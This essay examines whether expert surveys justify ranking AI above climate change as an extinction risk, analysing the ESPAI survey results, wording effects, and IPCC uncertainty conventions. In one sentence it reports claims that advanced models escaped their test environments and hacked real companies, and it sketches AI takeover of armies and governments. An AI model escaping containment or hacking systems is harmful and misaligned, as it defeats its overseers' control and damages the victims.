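# Deferring to experts on extinction risk from climate change and from AI

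## The argument from expert opinion

People who use the argument from expert opinion rank threats to human survival by what specialists on each threat believe. When they apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change, they usually conclude that AI is more likely to cause human extinction. Researchers in the two fields have answered questions about extinction very differently, and climate scientists have given hardly any numerical estimates.

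In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent. A later round of the same series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), had a median of 10 percent, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

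Climate science has no comparable median. In 2022 eleven scientists complained in a leading journal that their colleagues had neglected the worst outcomes of warming, and they told reporters that nobody knows how likely such outcomes are. Their lead author, Luke Kemp of the Center for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, did offer a personal judgement, reported in The Columbian, that extinction over the next century is "highly unlikely".

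### Terms

Extinction means the death of every human being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause extinction, applies this definition strictly, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if some people survived. An engineered virus that killed everyone, including people on remote islands, would count.

Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good. For example, AI systems might run the armies, the economy and the governments, and people would have no way to take back control. ESPAI asks for a single probability that covers both this outcome and extinction.

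A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity without ending the species. Writers often set the threshold at 10 percent, or about 800 million of the world's 8 billion people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and tracks their accuracy, used that threshold in a 2026 question about a disaster caused by AI, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold is lower. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Neither question is about extinction, but a headline about "AI catastrophe" could refer to either one.

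A domain expert is someone trained in the hazard's subject matter, such as a researcher who designs neural networks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the people who answer the AI surveys as domain experts and counts their direct knowledge of technical progress as a strength of the method.

Deference means adopting a belief because an expert holds it instead of judging the evidence oneself. For example, a patient defers to a cardiologist by taking a drug on the cardiologist's word without reading the trials.

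### Median and mean

The headline figures for AI are medians, and here the choice of average makes a large difference. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 60 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent, while the mean is 15.2 percent. The fifth person accounts for nearly all of the gap. Without her, the mean would be 4 percent. If she raised her answer to 100 percent, the mean would be 23.2 percent and the median would still be 5 percent.

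AI researchers' answers are lopsided in this way. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. In the latest round, the lowest quarter of answers were at most 1 percent and the highest quarter were at least 25 percent. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything.

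Either average can be justified. An outsider who thinks the five respondents are equally likely to have the right probability, and who knows nothing else, should adopt the mean, because her own probability is then the sum of one fifth of each answer. An outsider who suspects that the extreme answers come from carelessness or zeal has reason to prefer the median, which is unaffected by how extreme they are. Both averages hide the disagreement. A median of 5 percent means that half the respondents gave 5 percent or more and half gave 5 percent or less, so it is not evidence that the field has settled on 5 percent.

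### The case for ranking AI higher

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI researchers give AI a chance of causing extinction of at least several percent.
2. Climate scientists give climate change a far lower chance, or decline to give one.
3. An outsider should defer to each field on its own hazard.
4. So the outsider should rank AI above climate change as an extinction risk.

The blog post *5% chance of AI apocalypse* (2024) makes most of the argument from expert opinion with two quotations. It puts a press summary of the AI survey next to the MIT Climate Portal's answer to whether climate change will drive humans extinct ("Almost certainly not"), and leaves the reader to compare them.

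The argument is persuasive largely because its third premise describes how sensible people treat most technical dangers. *The ‘Don’t Look Up’ Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation republished, asks readers to imagine an incoming asteroid that half of all astronomers give at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. One would expect a deflection mission to follow, and few people would insist on checking the orbital calculations first. The essay criticizes the much weaker response to a similar warning about AI.

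The conclusion is also only an ordering, so it can survive large errors in the numbers. Take 0.1 percent, purely for illustration, as the chance that climate change causes extinction. The AI researchers' 5 percent could then be forty times too high and AI would still come out ahead. At 1 percent for climate change the margin shrinks to a factor of five. (Kemp has mentioned 1 percent, but as a hypothetical that would already be "way too high", and he did not offer it as his estimate.)

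The first two premises are weaker than they look. Premise 1 goes beyond the survey evidence, because the ESPAI question covers disempowerment as well as extinction. Speakers sometimes leave out disempowerment. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns against building superintelligent AI with current methods, described the median in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Respondents gave a single probability for both outcomes, so their answers can't be split. If many of them had mostly disempowerment in mind, the figure for extinction alone could be much lower.

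Premise 2 combines two claims, but only the claim that specialists give climate change a far lower probability supports the ranking. If specialists refuse to give a probability, an outsider who defers to them has only one number and cannot rank the two risks. The argument therefore has to rest on the climate specialists who do give a judgement. They use phrases such as "highly unlikely", which each reader may translate into a different number, so the argument relies on comparing a few verbal judgements with the median of a large survey.

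The one-sentence statement on AI that many technologists signed in 2023 is weak evidence that experts rank extinction risk from AI above that from climate change. It calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war", and leaves climate change out. But it gives no probabilities, and it introduces its two comparisons with "such as", so the omission may mean very little. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, quote the statement to dispute the priority.

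### The opposing argument

Critics of the ranking accept that experts generally deserve deference, but they argue that experts in one of these two fields have not earned it on this question.

1. How far an outsider should defer to a field depends on how well the field has tested its methods.
2. Climate science is a mature field, and its researchers have tested their models against observations.
3. AI researchers who put a number on extinction are guessing about systems that do not yet exist.
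4. So their figure deserves little or no deference.
5. So it gives no ground for ranking AI above climate change.

Several AI researchers endorse the third premise. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he doubted whether most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Some questions also required respondents to assume that machines will one day be able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying any mechanism.

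Even some people who give high figures concede that the risk is hard to estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern machine learning, recently called a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade not unreasonable, but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case*, 2026). The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet put a similar question to 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little is known for any estimate (Omni, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

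Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, have no unusual skill at forecasting as far as anyone knows. They warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. But they argue that society has to act on educated guesses, and that people who know the technology and have watched it develop are among the best placed to make them.

Premise 3 has also weakened somewhat since 2023. TVW mentions reports that existing advanced models broke out of their test environments and hacked into real companies. But any link between such break-ins and human extinction remains conjecture, so the premise still holds for the most important part of the question.

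The larger difficulty is in the move from step 4 to step 5, because little deference can produce a different ranking from no deference. Suppose an outsider thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the 5 percent figure is about right, and otherwise treats the danger from AI as zero. Her own estimate is then 0.5 percent. With climate change at the illustrative 0.1 percent, she still ranks AI higher, and her trust in the AI researchers would have to fall below one in fifty before the order changed. The opposing argument therefore requires almost no deference, or else a higher figure for climate change than the specialists quoted above would accept. Even where it succeeds, it does not show which hazard is more likely to cause extinction, or that the chance from AI is small.

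### What both arguments take for granted

Both sides assume that the members of each field are the relevant experts on extinction. In the first argument, the assumption is in the words "on its own hazard". It is less obvious in the second, which relies on climate scientists having tested models. Those models predict things like temperature and rainfall. Accurate temperature predictions support a judgement about extinction only if the scientists who made them also know what a hotter world would do to the last surviving communities.

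The asteroid comparison has the same gap. Astronomers can say whether an asteroid will hit and how much energy it will release. But whether anyone survives the following years depends on food stores, farming, disease and how governments behave, and astronomers have no special training in those.

The eleven scientists worried more about war, famine and economic crisis set off by warming than about the physical changes. One of them, the public health researcher Kristie Ebi, compared this with pandemic planning before COVID-19, when health professionals discussed how a disease would spread but left out lockdowns and broken supply chains. For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people are widely dispersed and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so the collapse of civilisation would not by itself amount to extinction. People who train neural networks have no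 obvious advantage in judging how many would survive such a collapse.

If the shared assumption is false, both arguments are weaker. The first no longer gives a reason to defer to either field on extinction. The contrast between the two fields in the second also fails, because climate science can be mature without being a mature science of human survival. The low estimates for climate change would then need other support.

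### Chance of extinction and expected harm

Ranking hazards by their chance of causing extinction can give a different order from ranking them by expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, hazard A has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people and otherwise does nothing, so its expected toll is 80 million deaths. Hazard B has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, which contributes 8 million deaths, and a 50 percent chance of killing 200 million, which contributes 100 million. A is ten times as likely to cause extinction, but B has the higher expected toll, at 108 million. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born after an extinction may rank A as worse, but that depends on a value judgement, which machine learning and climate physics cannot settle.

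The expert figures are relevant only to the first ranking. The MIT Climate Portal follows its "Almost certainly not" with a warning of very severe consequences for many people, and the two statements are consistent.

The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict between two surveys of AI researchers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked respondents what one thing worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. They take this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. But a person who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can worry more about a lesser harm that is already happening, so the result is compatible with the ESPAI medians. It does count against using those medians as a measure of the field's priorities.

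Priorities also depend on timing. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who signed the 2023 statement, has said that people had decades to respond to climate change but may not have that long with AI, according to International Business Times. If he is right, that is a reason to act on AI sooner, even if the two hazards are equally likely to cause extinction.

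## What surveys of AI researchers asked and what they found

Most figures quoted for "AI researchers" come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has hardly changed the questions. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions match those of 2016 and 2022. Answers from different years are therefore comparable, but a badly worded question would distort the results of every round.

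### How the survey works

AI Impacts picks respondents by publication record. In the first two rounds it invited authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 authors from six venues. Grace and colleagues found that widening the pool made no notable difference to opinion. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15 percent of those invited took part in 2023, so the results may have some non-response bias.

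Each respondent sees only part of the survey. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method, that most questions go to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents, so that AI Impacts can ask more questions without making the survey longer for anyone. Only about a quarter of respondents answered one of the questions on extinction because the rest received a different version, though some readers seem to have concluded that the rest had skipped it. In 2023, 95 percent of respondents answered one version or another.

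Random assignment also makes it possible to test how a question's wording affects the answers. If two randomly chosen groups each answer a different version of a question, and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is due to the wording.

### The questions about the worst outcomes

AI Impacts asks about the worst outcomes in two ways. In the outcomes question, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will eventually exist. They then divide 100 percent probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, which range from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

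Respondents to the extinction question give a single probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the question had three versions, and each respondent saw one. The versions differed only in the cause they named and whether they set a time limit. Grace and colleagues report the results.

| Version | Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
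|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are logically inconsistent. If humans die out because they cannot control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction. The loss-of-control version therefore describes a subset of what the general version describes, and its probability should be the same or lower, but respondents gave it a higher one. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce), so chance in how respondents were assigned to the versions probably doesn't explain it. In the 2022 round, the mean was also higher for the loss-of-control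 version, at 20.5 percent compared with 15.7 percent for the general one. Perhaps people find a specific way for things to go wrong easier to imagine than an unspecified one, and so judge it more likely.

Estimates were slightly lower for the question limited to the next hundred years than for the one with no time limit, as they should be. The small difference suggests that respondents place most of the danger within the next century, but it may also mean that they paid little attention to the time limit.

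Answers to the outcomes question and the extinction question also differ, even though nearly the same people answered both. In 2023 the mean probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9 percent, while the mean on the extinction question was between 14 and 19 percent, depending on the version. If anything, one would expect the first figure to be higher, because respondents to the outcomes question were told to assume that very capable machines will exist, and "extremely bad" is at least as broad a category as extinction or disempowerment. The format may explain the difference. On the extinction question people gave only a single number, but on the outcomes question their probabilities had to add up to 100 percent, so they could raise the bad outcome only by lowering others.

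The medians were steadier, at 5 percent for the outcomes question and 5 or 10 percent for the extinction question. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair if the aim is to learn whether the typical answer is closer to 5 percent or to one in a million. But whether it is 5 or 10 percent depends as much on the wording of the question as on anything that has changed since 2016.

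### Results of the four rounds

From 2022 onwards, the table gives answers to the general version of the extinction question. In 2016 AI Impacts asked only the outcomes question, so the median for that year is for "extremely bad" outcomes, and there is no mean for the general version. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the medians and means for 2022 and 2023 from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 results from Portfolio.

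| Year of survey | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% |

The often-quoted 5 percent comes from the first three rounds. The median in the fourth was 10 percent. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, so people are wrong to cite it as a reaction to the AI incidents of 2026.

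Portfolio also reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and had 1,580 left after removing people it had invited by mistake. The three versions of the extinction question received 1,489 answers in total, with a mean of 18.2 percent. Of those who answered, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. A second press account, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same median, mean and number of answers after rounding.

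The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably moved much less than that. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so few write 7 or 8 percent. The median can therefore jump from 5 to 10 percent when the share who answer 10 percent or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. In 2023 that share was between 41 and 51 percent, depending on the version, and in 2024 it was 51 percent across the versions. The mean of the general version rose by only about two percentage points.

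At least one survey outside the series, by Zhang and colleagues (2022), found a lower median of 2 percent on a similar question. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports this figure next to its own 5 percent. The argument from expert opinion would still hold at 2 percent, which is far above anything that "highly unlikely" usually means. But the 5 percent figure is one group's result with one set of questions.

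Many respondents seem to expect AI to turn out well but are unwilling to rule out disaster. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Most respondents (64 percent) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

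### What the figure does not measure

No version of the question is about extinction alone. AI Impacts added disempowerment because it wanted to cover every scenario that is "effectively the end of humanity", including those with survivors. Grace lists the resulting ambiguity among the survey's main weaknesses. She says there is some evidence that respondents assigned only a small part of their probability to literal extinction. Some mentioned other risks in written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction.

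That evidence is thin and nobody has quantified it, but its effect could be large. If a respondent answered 5 percent and meant literal extinction for only a fifth of that, they were giving extinction a 1 percent chance. Headlines in January 2024, which Scientific American summed up as a 5 percent chance that AI "could wipe out humanity", left out this distinction. According to Omni, Svenska Dagbladet's survey of Nordic researchers defined the "downfall of humanity" as extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future before 2050, so even its answers of 60 to 80 percent are also not estimates of extinction alone.

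Comparing the AI median with a climate scientist's view of extinction means comparing a broad outcome with a narrow one. To make the comparison fair, one could ask AI researchers about extinction alone, or ask climate scientists about extinction together with something similarly permanent, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

The time periods also differ. The general and loss-of-control versions have no deadline, so a respondent may be thinking of the year 2500, whereas Kemp's "highly unlikely" was about the next century. The hundred-year version is therefore the right one to compare with his judgement. Its median is also 5 percent, so the missing deadline distorts the comparison much less than the missing distinction between death and disempowerment.

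The survey question also does not specify what precautions people will take. Respondents who expect governments to intervene in time will give a low number, as will those who think the technology is harmless. When Scher cited the 10 percent median on TVW, he added the condition "if we keep building it", which is not in the question. The condition could matter a good deal, because a forecast that includes future precautions should usually be lower than one that assumes none.

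### Two dates for nearly the same event

These respondents' answers about automation are the clearest sign that wording affects them. AI Impacts asks some of them when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, meaning machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

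The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it did not give the same chance for every job until 2116. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio. The gap has been more than half a century in every round, even though the two events are close to identical. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do the surgeon's job.

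Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimate automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or may estimate when employers will adopt the machines rather than when the machines will be feasible.

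If the last two explanations are right, respondents thought the questions were about different events, and the gap is weaker evidence about how firm their beliefs are. In a second comparison, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the probability of high-level machine intelligence by fixed years, and asked the other half for the years by which it would reach fixed probabilities. The 50 percent point was 34 years away for respondents given years and 17 years away for those given probabilities. This gap is harder to explain away because both groups were given the same definition of the same event.

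In its 2022 summary, AI Impacts gave a headline forecast of 37 years to high-level machine intelligence and acknowledged that leaving out the answers about occupations biased the forecast. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later AI Impacts reanalysis, combines the answers about tasks and occupations. This gives a fairer summary, but averaging two contradictory answers doesn't show which one the respondents believe.

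Grace argues that a median extinction estimate of at least 5 percent is robust because it appears in all four questions. But AI Impacts tested only small changes, since all four questions ask for a percentage and mention human extinction. Estimated dates changed a lot when respondents had to approach the question differently, and AI Impacts has not tested a comparable change for extinction.

Surveys by other people rarely help to fill this gap, because they usually change the respondents along with the wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the general question before the event began. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, and the mean was 50.5 percent. But these people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the 2023 survey.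 They also picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and their question had an added parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded", so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to the wording.

### Whether "5 percent" is a firm belief

The largest framing effect on record comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI in different ways. One group first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than those given in the ordinary format by a factor of almost a million. A millionfold drop would turn an estimate of 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

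If AI researchers would do the same, premise 1 of the argument from expert opinion fails. An outsider who defers to them would have to choose between an estimate of 5 percent and one of almost zero, and which of the two hazards ranked higher would depend on the question's wording.

The experiment does not show which of the two answers is closer to what people believe. Answers may be too high when people have to think in whole percentages, because they have nothing to choose between 0 and 1. Reading about lightning may push answers down if people take it as a hint that the right answer is of a similar order of magnitude. Because the group received both the examples and the new format, the result does not separate their effects.

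The subjects were not AI researchers. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to their respondents, but suggest that expertise and quantitative training could reduce it. That is plausible, but even with that training, the estimated times until high-level machine intelligence differed by a factor of two.

Grace replies at more length in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001 percent, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. This is a good answer to the idea that people are rounding, but a weaker one to the idea that they use "5 percent" loosely to mean "unlikely but possible."

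She also argues that if 5 percent really means less than 1 percent, the many answers of 10 and 50 percent need explaining too, and it would be odd if they were all confused attempts to express tiny numbers. This is her strongest point. The spread that Grace and colleagues report for the general version in 2023 suggests that about a quarter of answers were roughly 1 percent or lower. For the median to fall to 1 percent, another quarter of the respondents, or a third of those who wrote more than 1 percent, would have to have meant 1 percent or less. Occasional carelessness would not produce that many errors, but an effect as strong as the one among the college graduates would.

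Her third argument is that people who think about AI risk for a long time will probably come across other examples of rare events. If such examples reliably lowered estimates, the respondents who had thought most about the subject should give the lowest ones, but their estimates are similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher. However, people who were worried from the start are more likely to have spent years thinking about the subject, so their higher estimates may come more from their initial worry than from their reflection.

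Finally, Grace notes that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that even if others reproduced it, the lower answers might not be more reliable. Both points are fair, and both are reasons to run the experiment on AI researchers, which would be cheap and would settle more than further argument.

In the FAQ, Grace also reports that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median answer of 5 percent, the same as the whole sample. She cites this to show that worried researchers are not driving the result. For these respondents, the subject had at most come up "in conversation a few times", so their answer can hardly have come from investigating it and is probably closer to an educated reaction. Only about 10 percent of all respondents said that the subject had been a particular interest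 of theirs.

The surveys are good evidence that most AI researchers, when asked, will not dismiss the possibility of extinction or something comparable, but poor evidence that their beliefs are precise enough to distinguish 5 percent from 1 percent. Whether AI still ranks as the greater extinction risk given this imprecision depends on how low the figure for climate change is and on how much of the 5 percent is for disempowerment rather than extinction.

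### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. This does not contradict ESPAI, because an open question of this kind records only each person's main worry. If a hundred researchers all gave extinction a 5 percent chance, and all believed that AI was already flooding public debate with falsehoods, it is quite possible that none of them would name extinction, and the survey result would be 0 percent.

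ESPAI contains both patterns. It also asks respondents how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 83 percent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 percent said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 percent said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet half the answers to the extinction question in that round were 10 percent or higher. The two surveys therefore differ mostly because they asked different questions, and they need not have reached different kinds of researcher.

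Every ESPAI question about the worst outcomes mentions extinction, so the survey cannot show how many researchers would raise it on their own. O'Donovan and colleagues did not prompt their respondents in this way, and only 3 percent brought it up. This fits the idea that many researchers give a probability of extinction when asked but seldom think about it otherwise.

Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, with similar results. They had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning, including preprints, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10 percent or more. When asked about the main danger of the next ten years, however, 37.9 percent chose malicious use,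 and 28.2 percent chose structural effects such as the concentration of power and economic upheaval. Fewer chose AI systems that pursue goals contrary to human intentions.

Cybernews also asked about AI systems that can improve themselves. Playtech reports that 30.4 percent of respondents found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. But almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt. Sandle (2026) appears to describe the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, where he writes that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping.

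The share of respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance is close to ESPAI's, but this only weakly confirms that result. With 103 respondents, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points in either direction. A catastrophe also doesn't have to kill everyone or leave the survivors permanently powerless, so a researcher could give it a 10 percent chance and still think extinction very unlikely.

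## Why climate scientists seldom put a number on human extinction

AI Impacts can report a median because it asked thousands of AI researchers for a number. Climate science has written rules about when an expert should state a probability, which come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

### The IPCC's rules for stating uncertainty

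The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave authors one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. The likelihood scale assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven phrases.

| Phrase | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
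| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

On this scale, the AI researchers' median of 5 percent counts as "very unlikely". A climate scientist who called extinction "very unlikely" could therefore have the same probability in mind as an AI researcher who wrote 5 percent. Kemp's "highly unlikely" is not one of the scale's seven phrases.

The scale is also coarse at the bottom. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in 10 million, a difference that matters to an outsider who wants to rank extinction risks. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give an exact range when they have enough information, but that is possible only for outcomes that scientists understand well.

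Confidence is a judgement about how well supported a finding is. Authors rate it from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how much experts agree, and they must not treat it as a probability. A person can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. She might also say there is a 50 percent chance that a newly discovered mushroom is poisonous, and mean only that she has no idea. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express such ignorance.

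Authors who know only the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude, may state their confidence but not a likelihood. They may state a probability once analysis or expert judgement supports a range, but they need high or very high confidence to give one for a single event. When scientists barely understand the causes of an outcome or cannot measure them, authors should describe only the evidence and the agreement, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement", without giving a probability or a level of confidence.

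Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, easily meets the IPCC's standard for assigning a probability. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Scientists can check it against the physics of clouds and water vapour, temperature records since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. Even so, *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* recounts that the usual range stayed at 1.5 to 4.5 °C for decades, until the IPCC narrowed it in its sixth assessment report. Scientists have no past cases of human extinction to study and no tested model of how the last communities would die, so by the IPCC's standards extinction probably should not be given a number.

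Still, the rules do not forbid authors to discuss extinction. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage them to report on improbable outcomes with severe consequences, using numbers "when possible", and suggest formal methods for collecting expert judgements. IPCC authors could in principle use these methods to estimate the risk of extinction. The rules deter casual estimates, but that doesn't fully explain why no one has tried to produce a careful one.

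The IPCC's working groups have also differed in how they express uncertainty. Before 2010, the physical science group mostly stated likelihoods, while the impacts group used a mixture of likelihood and confidence, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010). Probabilities were therefore most common among the scientists whose subject has least to do with who would survive.

### Projections that depend on emissions

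Even the IPCC's firmest estimates do not give an overall probability, because they depend on how much people will emit. *Climate change*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists five of the emission scenarios from the IPCC's sixth assessment report. They range from one in which countries limit warming to 1.5 °C to one in which they reverse their climate policies and burn fossil fuels to grow their economies quickly. The IPCC gives a median and a range of warming for each scenario, but it does not estimate how probable each scenario is, since that depends largely on political choices.

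To calculate the chance of extinction from climate change, one would need three quantities for every scenario and every level of warming:

P(extinction) = sum of P(scenario) × P(warming, given the scenario) × P(extinction, given the warming)

Estimating the risk of extinction from climate change requires the probability of each emissions scenario, the probability of a given level of warming under each scenario, and the probability of extinction at that level of warming. The IPCC supplies only the second. The missing scenario probabilities can change the answer a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of passing 4 °C is 1 percent under low emissions, 10 percent under medium emissions and 50 percent under high emissions. Someone who gives the three scenarios probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 percent gets an overall chance of 6.6 percent. Someone who accepts the same climate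 science but gives the scenarios probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent gets 20.2 percent, about three times as high.

AI researchers who answered the ESPAI question had to make this kind of political forecast themselves, so it is partly a matter of convention that their field gives a number and climate science doesn't. An IPCC author could combine the scenarios into a single probability in the same way, but it would depend on her political judgments as well as on physics.

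The last factor, the chance of extinction at a given level of warming, is the hardest to estimate. The IPCC has noted that few researchers have estimated the total worldwide impact of warming of 3 °C or more, and it is even harder to estimate the chance that such warming would kill everyone.

### What surveys have asked climate scientists

Journalists have surveyed IPCC authors at least twice. In 2021 the journal Nature approached 233 of them and received 92 replies. Gizmodo reported that most respondents expected "catastrophic" impacts in their lifetimes, and The Irish Times reported that most expected warming of at least 3 °C by the end of the century. In 2024 the Guardian contacted 843 people who had been senior authors of IPCC reports since 2018. Of the 383 who answered, 77 percent predicted at least 2.5 °C of warming by 2100, Common Dreams reported. Nearly three quarters blamed a lack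 of political will, and 60 percent blamed corporate interests such as fossil fuel companies.

These results are gloomy, but the main questions were about temperature and damage, not human extinction. "Catastrophic" has no agreed meaning in this field, and a scientist may use it for a famine that kills millions or for the loss of most coral reefs. One South African respondent to the Guardian expected "a semi-dystopian future" with great suffering in the global South, which would be terrible but would not be extinction.

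**No survey appears to have asked climate scientists for a probability of human extinction.** The comparison between the two fields depends on this gap. Premise 2 of the argument from expert opinion allows for climate scientists who decline to give a probability, but scientists can decline only if they are asked, and there is no sign that more than a few have been. 80,000 Hours may well be right that "most scientists" think it close to impossible for climate change to cause extinction directly, but it cites no survey to support this.

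The Independent reported a poll by Yale University's climate communication program in which 39 percent of Americans put the chance that climate change will drive humans extinct above 50 percent. Nobody can say how far climate scientists' opinions differ from the public's, though the scientists who have commented publicly sound very different.

### What individual scientists have said

The fullest treatment of extinction in a leading journal is *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp, Xu and nine colleagues (2022). They ask whether climate change could end in worldwide societal collapse or human extinction, and call this "a dangerously underexplored topic". Their aim was a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change, according to Borenstein (2022).

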